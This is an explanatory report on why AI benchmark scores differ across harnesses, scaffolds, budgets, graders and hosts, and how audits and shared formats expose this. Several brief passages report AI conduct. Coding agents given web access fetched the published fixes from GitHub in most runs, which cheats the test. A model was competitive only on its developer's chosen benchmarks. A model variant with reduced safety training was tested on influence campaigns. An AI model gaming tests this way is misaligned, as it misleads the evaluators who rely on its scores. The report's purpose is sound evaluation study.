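# Can a common evaluation protocol make capability and safety scores comparable across AI models with different training histories?

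## What makes two models' scores comparable?

Developers, buyers and regulators compare AI models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One of the best known, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), tests knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. In 2023, Meta's language model LLaMA 65B had two published MMLU scores, 63.7% and 48.8%. The model and the questions were the same, but the scores differed because of the harness, the software that sends test items to a model, collects its answers and scores them.

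Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced a gap in LLaMA's MMLU scores to differences between evaluation harnesses. Users had noticed that LLaMA scored far lower on the company's public leaderboard than in Meta's own paper, so Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran eight models through three harnesses. The original MMLU code compares the probabilities that a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable as its answer. HELM, a harness from Stanford, lets the model produce its next word freely. If another word is more probable than all four letters, the model gets no credit for that question, even if it ranks the right letter above the other three. The leaderboard used a January 2023 version of a harness from the research lab EleutherAI, which compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both letter and text. Its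 prompt also omitted the line that names the subject.

| Model | HELM | Original MMLU code | EleutherAI harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7 | 63.6 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1 | 55.8 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6 | 26.2 | 33.3 |

LLaMA 65B scores higher than Falcon 40B on MMLU under two of the three harnesses and lower under the third. No fixed correction would convert one harness's scores into another's. LLaMA 65B scores 14.9 points lower on the EleutherAI harness than on HELM and Falcon 40B scores 4.4 points lower, but GPT-NeoX scores 7.7 points higher. EleutherAI's contributors later rewrote their MMLU code to match the original implementation.

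Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, found that developers who report the same benchmark may still use different versions, tools or settings. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, pointed out that on published scores alone, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 looked like the best model for agentic coding, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. He did not believe this ranking, but the developers had published too little about their setups for anyone to check it.

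### Protocols, cards and training histories

A harness is one part of an evaluation protocol, which *Best Practice* (2026) defines as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". *Best Practice* is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union. The protocol includes the test items, the prompt, any tools, the sampling settings that control randomness in the output, the limit on text or attempts, and the grader, which may itself be a model (a judge). When the model works as an agent, the protocol also includes a scaffold, the software that supplies tools and runs the model in a loop.

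Comparability also depends on how evaluators access each model. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, splits the influences on a score into benchmark setup and model access, because the same open model can score differently depending on which company's servers run it.

Readers can learn very little from a benchmark's name about what a score measures or how it was produced. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH back to its source. The number is the model's accuracy on the advanced-math portion of MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family, as run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

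Developers publish many scores in model cards and system cards. A model card, a format proposed in 2018, describes one model's intended uses, performance, and training and evaluation data. A system card covers the whole product, which may combine several models with filters and other software. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, found that these documents vary so much in breadth and depth that comparison is difficult. Developers can also use either type of card to make the disclosures required by California's SB 53, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Results that a developer reports about its own model are called first-party results, and those reported by anyone else are called third-party results.

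No evaluation protocol covers a model's training history, meaning the data, methods and tools used to build it. In pretraining, the developer trains a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Post-training turns that network into something people can use. A disclosure template in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) lists the usual steps: supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences, feedback from humans or another AI model, and safety tuning. Developers combine these steps differently, and the data for each may come from people, other models or both.

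Post-training alone can change a model's score. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that its 65B model scored 63.4% on MMLU, and 68.9% after brief fine-tuning on instructions. The fine-tuning probably made the model better at following test prompts rather than teaching it much new law or chemistry, though the two scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

### Three senses of "comparable"

People who call two scores comparable may mean that the testers followed the same procedure, that the scores are on the same scale, so the size of the gap between them is meaningful, or that the scores measure the same property. Most practical checks address procedure. For instance, Reuel and colleagues flag a result when reports for the same model and benchmark diverge by more than 5%, and list the settings that differ. They separately consider whether someone could rerun the test, how complete its documentation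 is, and who reported the result. These checks are useful, but two scores can pass all of them without being on the same scale or measuring the same property.

Perplexity shows how the scale can slip. It is a measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A common script computes it per token, the token being the unit into which a model cuts its text:

perplexity = exp(total prediction loss ÷ number of tokens)

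Two models can be run with the same script, but they split text into tokens differently, so their losses are divided by different numbers of tokens. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives perplexities for two models on the same text. Per token, OPT-6.7B has a perplexity of 10.86 and Llama-2-7B has 5.47, about half. When the same total loss is divided by the number of words instead, the perplexities are 12.29 and 8.79. These figures imply that Llama-2 splits the text into roughly a fifth more tokens than OPT does, which lowers its average loss per token and therefore its per-token perplexity. Llama-2 still predicts the text better, but by much less than the per-token figures suggest.

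A case from June 2026 shows that two scores can measure different properties even when the test procedure and scale are the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two configurations of one model. They share the same underlying weights, the learned numbers that make up the network, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic found that Fable 5 scores much like Mythos 5 when its safety classifiers do not trigger, and like a different model, Opus 4.8, when they do. If both configurations took the same hacking test, the number of tasks solved would reflect the skill of the weights for Mythos 5 but largely the safeguards for Fable 5.

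The International Network asks evaluators to define the measurement construct, the property a test is meant to measure, before they choose a benchmark. A test has construct validity if it measures that property. The Fable 5 score would be a valid measure of what the public can get from the product, but it is a poor measure of what the underlying neural network can do.

Two models' scores can be comparable even if the test procedures aren't identical. Nearly every evaluator words the prompt differently on the science test GPQA-Diamond, yet Epoch AI found that developers' scores match those from independent runs. This finding covers only one simple test and one kind of variation, and the LLaMA 65B results are a reason not to assume it holds elsewhere.

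### A rough decomposition of a score

It helps to think of any reported score as a sum:

**observed score = underlying ability or disposition + task familiarity + effect of the setup + grading error + sampling error**

A capability score measures ability, or how well a model performs tasks. A safety score measures disposition, or how a model behaves when harm is possible, such as how often it complies with harmful requests. Task familiarity is an advantage from practice on the kind of task in the test, without having seen the items themselves. It differs from contamination, in which the test items or their answers were in the training data, though both come from training history and can inflate a score. Sampling error comes from chance in which questions are on the test and which answers the model produces.

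Two models' scores are comparable when their errors are equal, even if they aren't zero, because equal errors cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. For example, a grader that marks every model three points too low doesn't change their ranking. A common protocol can make only some of these errors equal.

| Term | What a common protocol can hold equal | What still depends on the model |
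|---|---|---|
| Ability or disposition | Nothing; this is the object of the comparison | All of it |
| Task familiarity | Nothing, unless the protocol includes training | Practice during training |
| Effect of the setup | Prompt, tools, sampling settings, budget, access | How well those choices suit the model |
| Grading error | The grader and its instructions | How often the grader misjudges this model's style of answer |
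| Sampling error | Number of items and of repeated runs | How much the model's answers vary between runs |

The row on setup is the one most likely to mislead, because a protocol can give every model the same settings without those settings affecting every model equally. On MMLU, one change of harness lowered LLaMA 65B's score by almost 15 points and raised GPT-NeoX's by nearly 8. Everyone who used the EleutherAI harness in early 2023 was following a common protocol, and it still put LLaMA 65B behind Falcon 40B.

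The two LLaMA comparisons also show how the sum helps explain a gap between scores. The same model scored 63.7 and 48.8, so ability and familiarity cancel and the gap must come from setup and grading. The scores of 63.4 and 68.9 come from the same setup but different training, so that gap is some blend of ability and familiarity, plus a little luck, in proportions that can't be worked out from the two scores.

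The equation is only an aid to thought. Nobody has fitted it to data, and it is wrong in at least one respect, because the effect of a setup depends on the model and isn't simply added to the score. Existing statistical methods can do part of the job. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards agency, fitted generalised linear mixed models (a form of regression that allows for variation between groups) to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method estimates the difficulty of each question and divides the variation in scores among its sources. Even so, it is hard to see how answers from a single test could separate a model's ability from its practice, because the answers always reflect both.

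### What the comparison is for

How strict a protocol should be depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. The International Network distinguishes grading answers from generating them. Graders and scoring criteria should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings can differ if the goal is to find out what a model is capable of.

A ranking for people choosing a product should compare the public version of each model, with its safeguards on, under the same ordinary conditions. For agents, Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually enough to compare models. It warns that customising the harness for each model makes direct comparison difficult and risks tuning to the test.

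When the goal is instead to estimate the best that models can do, a uniform prompt can be unfair, because a prompt that works badly with a model gives little information about its limits. Evaluators therefore search for the prompt, settings and tools that get the best performance out of each model, a process called elicitation; for agents, Epoch AI points to leading commercial products such as Claude Code. Evaluators should then spend equal effort on each model, though effort is much harder to specify than a prompt. They also risk tuning the setup too closely to the particular questions. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score, with no overlap between the sets.

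Assessing risk rather than typical performance changes which statistic to report, and sometimes what to test. An average is a fair summary of typical performance, but a model that behaves well on average may still do something terrible once. The International Network gives worst-case statistics as the example for risk assessment. Its guidance does not cover attacks on safeguards or tests of how a model tends to behave.

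Developers sometimes test a model in a different form from the one they release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards that apply in production. To measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign, the company used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. This is a sensible way to learn what the model could do if its refusals failed, but the result is not comparable with scores for models as customers receive them.

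The number of models to compare can depend on the purpose of the comparison. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 count as two entries in a ranking of products, but as one in an estimate of the best their shared network can do. In a judgement of risk, whether they count as one or two depends on how hard it is to get past Fable 5's classifiers.

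## What do published scores tell us about how they were produced?

Most published scores come without the settings needed to rerun the test. Reuel and colleagues audited public evaluation results as of June 2026 to measure how common this is. Their collection held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations, including model developers and third parties. It leans towards English-language benchmarks and the largest models.

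### Missing settings

The audit counts combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, such as GPT-5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. For ordinary tests, Reuel and colleagues looked for only two settings, the temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are) and the maximum answer length. For tests of agents, they also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on each run. Of 50,461 combinations, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of the settings that applied. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. None of the agent results reported the plan or the limits.

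Passing this check would not guarantee that anyone could reproduce a score, because the check doesn't cover random seeds or hardware. For ordinary tests, it also doesn't cover the harness, which accounted for the 15-point gap between LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores.

Developers disclosed less about how they produced their scores than third parties did. Across the 180 model-benchmark pairs for which the collection has results from both, third parties reported an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and developers reported 0.0%.

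That zero is hard to take literally. Google, for example, has published a separate document on its test methods for releases after Gemini 2.5. The audit counts a setting as missing if it never reached the collection, and the software that gathers results may well miss a footnote or a separate document. The overall figure also depends on what is in the collection. The project's website, Evaluation Cards' *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, covers 134,652 combinations and reports that 78% have an undisclosed setting. The difference of almost 20 points more likely comes from new sources or a revised check than from a sudden change in how people report results. On either figure, a reader who picks a published score at random probably cannot rerun the test.

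The audit's figure for benchmark documentation needs more caution, because it is weak evidence about how well creators documented their benchmarks. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the 28 items of information that Reuel and colleagues looked for, such as the test's goals and known limitations. Much of that information comes from descriptive cards that software generates from a benchmark's paper and data pages, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% for completeness and the rest scored 11%, so the low median mostly reflects how few benchmarks had a card. Even a high figure would be little evidence of a benchmark's quality, because a poor test can have a thorough description.

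### When two reporters disagree

A published score can be checked against another organisation's result for the same model and benchmark, but such a result rarely exists. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs in the audit, 98.2% had results from only one party. Results from multiple organisations are more common for popular tests. On MMLU-Pro, 166 of 401 models had results from at least two organisations.

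Reuel and colleagues give two very different rates of disagreement among scores reported by several parties. Using a threshold of 5% of the metric's full range, they found divergence in 7.2% of the pairs with several reporters, but in 51.9% (94 of 181) of the "multi-organization metric groups".

The two figures differ because they have different denominators. A metric group holds scores from different organisations for the same model, benchmark and metric, so a reader can compare them directly. About 900 pairs (1.8%) have several reporters, and the 181 metric groups can cover at most 181 of them. In the other 700 or more, it seems that no two organisations reported a score on the same metric, so no disagreement could be detected. The 7.2% figure still counts those pairs as if their reporters had agreed. The higher figure is therefore the better estimate of how often organisations disagree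 when they measure the same thing, although it comes from a small, non-random sample.

The 5% threshold does not account for sampling error. The AIME, a mathematics competition that developers use as a benchmark, has 30 problems a year. If a model solves two more problems in one run than in another, its score moves by 6.7 points, enough to count as a disagreement. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so a four-point gap amounts to about 480 questions. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large, but the gap still falls below the threshold. Some of the 94 divergent groups may therefore differ only by chance, and some of the other 87 may contain real differences in setup.

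Some published scores may disagree because they are for different models. Hugging Face reported an MMLU-Pro score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and the two organisations may have tested different ones. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that their software will find false disagreements if it merges two benchmarks with similar names.

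### Capability tests and safety tests

Developers also choose which results to publish. *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (Orallo, Romero and colleagues, 2026), a monthly newsletter, summarises a preprint on the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% were each highlighted by only one developer. Developers also described the same benchmark as measuring different skills in different releases.

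That freedom can make a model look more capable than it is. Orallo and colleagues report that CAISI, NIST's evaluation arm, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. The model was competitive on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported, but did less well on a held-out set that CAISI had committed to in advance.

Outsiders appear to check safety scores more often than capability scores. In the audit by Reuel and colleagues, the developer was the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones, but 0.8% on safety benchmarks. A language model sorted the benchmarks into these categories from their names, and people then checked its work. The safety category covers tests of harm avoidance and toxicity, and tests in which someone tries to provoke bad behaviour.

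The 0.8% probably describes public safety benchmarks better than it describes the safety tests that matter most to a release. Developers run many of those tests on private material or on model versions that nobody else can use, such as Anthropic's variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training. The share of developer-only results can therefore be low even if developers do a great deal of safety testing that outsiders cannot check.

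Agent benchmarks have the highest share of scores reported only by developers, and none of the agent results in the audit came with a plan or limits. Readers need the settings most for these results, because an agent's score depends on its tools, its scaffold and how long it may keep working.

### One coding benchmark, many setups

Even when developers do describe their setups, the scores can be hard to compare. One example is SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard test of coding ability in model releases. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a problem that someone reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code to pass tests that the model cannot see.

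Anthropic changed its setup in nearly every release, while OpenAI kept largely to one of its own.

| Model | What the developer ran |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 tasks, with tools for running commands, editing files and planning |
| Claude 4 | All 500 tasks, without the planning tool and with reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Apparently the same setup as Claude 4, averaged over 5 runs |
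| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning on, averaged over 25 runs |
| Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 | Maximum reasoning effort and default sampling settings, averaged over 5 runs |
| OpenAI's o3-mini and later models | 477 tasks, averaged over 4 runs for o3-mini |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently all 500 tasks, with tools for running commands, handling files and submitting an answer, averaged over 10 runs |

Anthropic's results table for Opus 4.6 puts scores from several of these setups side by side. Only the Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scores came from matching setups.

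Averaging over 25 runs instead of 5 makes a score more precise but does not tend to raise or lower it, whereas leaving out tasks can do either. Suppose a model solves 382 of OpenAI's 477 tasks, or 80.1%. On all 500 tasks, it would score 76.4% if it failed the 23 that OpenAI left out and 81.0% if it solved them all. That 4.6-point range is large for this benchmark, on which the best score rose by only six points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before OpenAI published its critique. Changes to tools and reasoning could have larger effects, and there is no similar way to calculate their maximum.

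Repeated runs change what a score means if the developer combines them by vote. If a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and gives many different wrong answers in the rest, an average over runs gives it 0.4 for that problem, whereas a vote over 64 attempts will almost always give it full marks. On the AIME, OpenAI scored o1 on its most common answer in 64 attempts at each problem, and o3 on its most common answer in 8. By GPT-5, it had apparently stopped voting, and it let the model use tools. OpenAI did warn in a footnote against directly comparing AIME results with and without tools.

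Even a complete description of the setup would not have revealed a serious fault in SWE-bench Verified itself. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, partly because of contamination and partly because many of the hidden tests were wrong. It had asked experienced software engineers to review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Most often, the tests required details of the solution that the task did not specify. For example, one task asks for a program to read Python's type hints, but its tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a working solution that uses a different function name will fail.

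About 82 tasks, or 16% of SWE-bench Verified, are flawed. A model with no inside knowledge of the tests would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84%, however well it could program. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later reported that frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is already close to the best scores on SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI abandoned it.

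### What a shared format makes visible

Every Eval Ever, the repository that supplied the results for the Evaluation Cards audit, stores scores from many sources in one format. By May 2026, Batzner and colleagues had gathered more than 200,000 results in it. Each record has up to five blocks of information:

- **Source:** who ran the test, whether they also developed the model, and whether the score comes from a run or from a document such as a paper or leaderboard.
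- **Model:** which model it was, and which service or software ran it.
- **Settings:** the temperature, the number of samples and similar choices.
- **Results:** the score, its uncertainty, the range of the metric and whether lower is better. A score of 0.31 is good on a measure of toxicity but poor as a pass rate on coding tasks.
- **Individual answers (optional):** each prompt, answer and mark, and for agents also the tools they called.

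Few of these fields are compulsory. If a contributor does not know the temperature, the record marks it as missing instead of filling in a default. Batzner and colleagues made most fields optional because a stricter standard would exclude many existing results. About 71% of the runs came through alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, and papers rarely present their results in a form that software can read.

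That choice leaves many gaps. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each field had an entry, weighting the 31 source formats equally. The model's name was always present, but the temperature and maximum length appeared only 23% of the time, and the service that ran the model 27%. When each result is weighted equally instead, the service is unknown for 98% of results.

The repository also keeps results that contradict each other, and its maintainers do not rule on which of two valid runs is right. Every run gets its own random identifier, because no fixed list of settings is sure to cover everything that might affect a score. The software flags likely duplicates but still accepts them. Nobody can alter an accepted record. Contributors correct mistakes by adding a new record that points to the old one, and maintainers can mark a record as disputed or retracted without deleting it.

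This policy makes sense for LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores, an example from Batzner and colleagues. The two records list the same model and benchmark but different harnesses, so readers can see where to look for the cause of the gap. Deleting either record would destroy that evidence. If someone adds a third score without naming the harness, the software issues a warning, and an analyst can leave that record out. Leshem Choshen, one of the project's leaders, says in IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* that discrepancies will come to light once everything is in one place.

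Individual answers can reveal differences that the listed settings do not. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three older open models and compared the results with HELM's official ones. One benchmark asks whether two product listings describe the same item. The official run and the new one used the same instructions, source files and random seed, and both had 1,000 questions with identical ID numbers, but they shared no questions. A software library had changed how it ordered the data, so the same seed selected different products. Matching the answers by ID number would therefore have paired answers to different questions.

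In another case, Pythia-6.9B had an official score of zero on a reasoning test. The stored answers were all empty, while those from the new run had some text and earned some credit. The model had written answers in the official run, but each began with a line break, which the harness treated as the signal to stop. The shared format showed that the answers were empty, but Batzner and colleagues had to go back to HELM's own files and code to find out why.

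This kind of harmonisation converts results from different sources to a shared format, but it does not change the protocols that produced them. The harness entry helps explain why LLaMA 65B has two scores, but it can't be used to convert one into the other. The models have to be run again to get scores from one protocol. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in the repository would cost about $221,000, assuming the prices of a mid-range model and a judge to grade the answers. This excludes the extra cost of testing agents, which could make the total far higher.

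## How far can the test setup move a capability score?

Some of the settings missing from most published results affect scores more than others. Rewording the prompt of a multiple-choice test barely changes a recent model's score, but a new scaffold can change a coding agent's score by more than ten points.

### Prompts and sampling settings

GPQA-Diamond has 198 four-option science questions, so an evaluator has little to decide beyond the prompt wording and sampling settings. Even so, Epoch AI found three different prompts across four common evaluation libraries, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. When it ran gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, with various prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. Six points is about 12 questions, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI kept the setup the same.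 The prompt may still have a small effect that 198 questions are too few to detect.

The HELM reruns by Batzner and colleagues also show how often individual marks change when someone repeats a test with the same harness, but they don't measure how much two different harnesses would disagree. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the marks matched, and random variation in the models' answers could explain the rest. The total score can change by much less than 8 percentage points, because answers that change from wrong to right offset those that change from right to wrong.

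### Scaffolds

Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Some changes to the test setup affect scores much less. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models through three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, the pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and most of those differences could be chance. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40, so two scaffolds with nearly the same score can have very different running costs.

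### The computing environment

Agents write and run programs, so their scores also depend on the machine they use. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Anthropic had noticed that its scores did not match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but shut down any task that exceeded it, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed short spikes.

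Anthropic then ran one Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six resource limits, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap at all. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strict limit to 2.1% at three times the recommended amounts, but the score did not clearly change because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Between three times the recommended amounts and no cap, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4 points, so the agent must have solved some tasks in ways the tighter limits had ruled out. Overall, the score was 6 points higher with no cap than under strict enforcement.

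One of the tasks involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models first install a large collection of data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit the machine runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. Giving every model the same machine therefore doesn't remove the machine's effect on scores, because a tight memory limit penalises models that tend to install large packages.

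The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. In a test of 227 problems with ten attempts at each, increasing memory to five times the baseline raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the testers have documented and matched their configurations. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but Anthropic tested mainly its own models, and the right threshold will differ between benchmarks. Anthropic also recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise.

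Internet access can matter far more than memory. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) first let coding agents use the web while working on SWE-bench Verified. In 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network access except to the model.

### Token budgets and repeated attempts

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measures how much those limits lower scores. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same scaffold and much larger token budgets than usual.

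| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

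The gains on the two coding benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. That does not explain the result on HealthBench, where the models gained almost nothing from over 600 times the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

Newer models generally made better use of large token budgets, so testing with a small budget can understate how much they have improved on older models. McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting each model's score against the number of tokens used and comparing models at the same budget, across a wide range of budgets.

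McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit more than one answer. Counting the best submission instead of the first raised scores by an average of 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when they were not. Even the 9.3-point gain is generous, because a model got credit if any of its answers was correct, whether or not it could tell which one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer of the models that received no feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

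Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before they act. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, compared GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at three levels of this setting. Gemini's score rose from 32.3 at the low level to 55.9 at the high level, while GPT-5.4's rose only from 57.8 to 60.2. Testing both models at the same level would count as a common protocol, but GPT-5.4 led by 25.5 points at the low level and 4.3 at the high level.

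### Graders

A grader can fail a correct answer because of its format. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs of GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Epoch AI explains that its grader gives no credit unless the answer has the form "Answer:" followed by a letter. For models like this one, the score depends on both how much science they know and how well they follow the formatting instruction.

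Open-ended answers often need another model to judge them, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of judge can affect scores considerably. The problem is greater when the judge assesses harmful answers. On tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents, a second model plays the customer and so influences the conversation. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the customer for every agent in one tau-bench comparison, even though Haiku was also one of the agents tested.

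### Interfaces and hosting providers

Evaluators usually reach a model through an API, an interface for sending requests from software. Most companies support OpenAI's Chat Completions API format, which makes it convenient for testing many models, but some models do worse with it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer Responses API, and the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 points on tau-bench between its own interface and Chat Completions. Both developers have an interest in promoting their own interfaces, but a protocol that sends every model's requests through Chat Completions could still put some models at a serious disadvantage.

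An open model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers and kept everything else the same. The provider affected every model's score, by varying amounts. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers, and others rejected requests because there were too many. In one case, Amazon's Bedrock service never received the reasoning setting for gpt-oss from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, so the model performed the same at the low, medium and high settings.

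Providers had more trouble with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with established models such as Qwen3. Independent evaluators are most likely to run into such faults when they test a model soon after its release, which is also when people most want the results.

Epoch AI's experiment exaggerates the effect on the scores Epoch normally publishes. In the experiment, Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them wrong, whereas it usually makes sure that almost no errors remain before reporting a score. The results are a better guide to what can happen when an evaluator doesn't check the logs.

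### Where developers and independent testers agree

Despite these sources of variation, developers' published scores on GPQA-Diamond are close to independent ones. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the developer's score with its own.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error of Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
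| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and the largest is 2.8 points. This is good evidence against large, routine exaggeration on this benchmark. It is weaker evidence that the scores are equal, because with these standard errors a gap would need to be roughly four to six points to be significant. Mistral's published figure came from a third party whose result the company had endorsed.

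The scores do not agree for every model. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings, but it could not identify which ones were responsible because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

Simple question tests are easier to reproduce than agent tests because the model gives one response to a fixed question, and the grader only has to find a letter in it. An agent may take dozens of steps, each depending on the results of earlier ones, so a small mismatch between the model and the test setup can have a large effect. If an awkward tool format gave every step a 0.5% chance of ruining the attempt, a 50-step task would fail for that reason about 22% of the time. Real agents recover from many of their mistakes, so this calculation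 is only an illustration. Agent tests also leave the evaluator far more to choose, including the tools, the machine and the rules for stopping.

### One scaffold for all, or the best one for each?

Since the scaffold can have such a large effect, some evaluators give every model the same one. The maintainers of SWE-bench use mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and no other tools. The model chooses a command, reads the output and repeats. The maintainers say they fix faults and clarify the prompt but do not tune the setup for higher scores.

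SWE-rebench, a separate benchmark that keeps collecting new coding problems, also uses one minimal scaffold. Every model gets the same prompts, up to 128,000 tokens of context and five runs. The sampling settings instead follow each developer's recommendations. SWE-rebench acknowledges that a tailored scaffold might score higher, but aims for a reliable baseline in a common setting.

Their main argument is that tailored scaffolds reward the effort put into tuning them. Teams often develop scaffolds on tasks from SWE-bench itself, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the benchmark. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* mentions a more direct problem in tau-bench, where an official scaffold loaded worked examples that overlapped with the test. Effort can also raise scores in less suspicious ways. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with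 a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

However, a common scaffold can still favor some models over others. The instructions for SWE-rebench's text-based mode require exactly one command per response and state that two will cause an error. This suits a model that has learned to work one command at a time better than one that has learned to send several together. A scaffold's rules can also change between versions. The first major release of mini-SWE-agent extracted commands from the model's text, while the second uses the model's built-in format for calling tools. According to SWE-bench, results from the two are not necessarily comparable.

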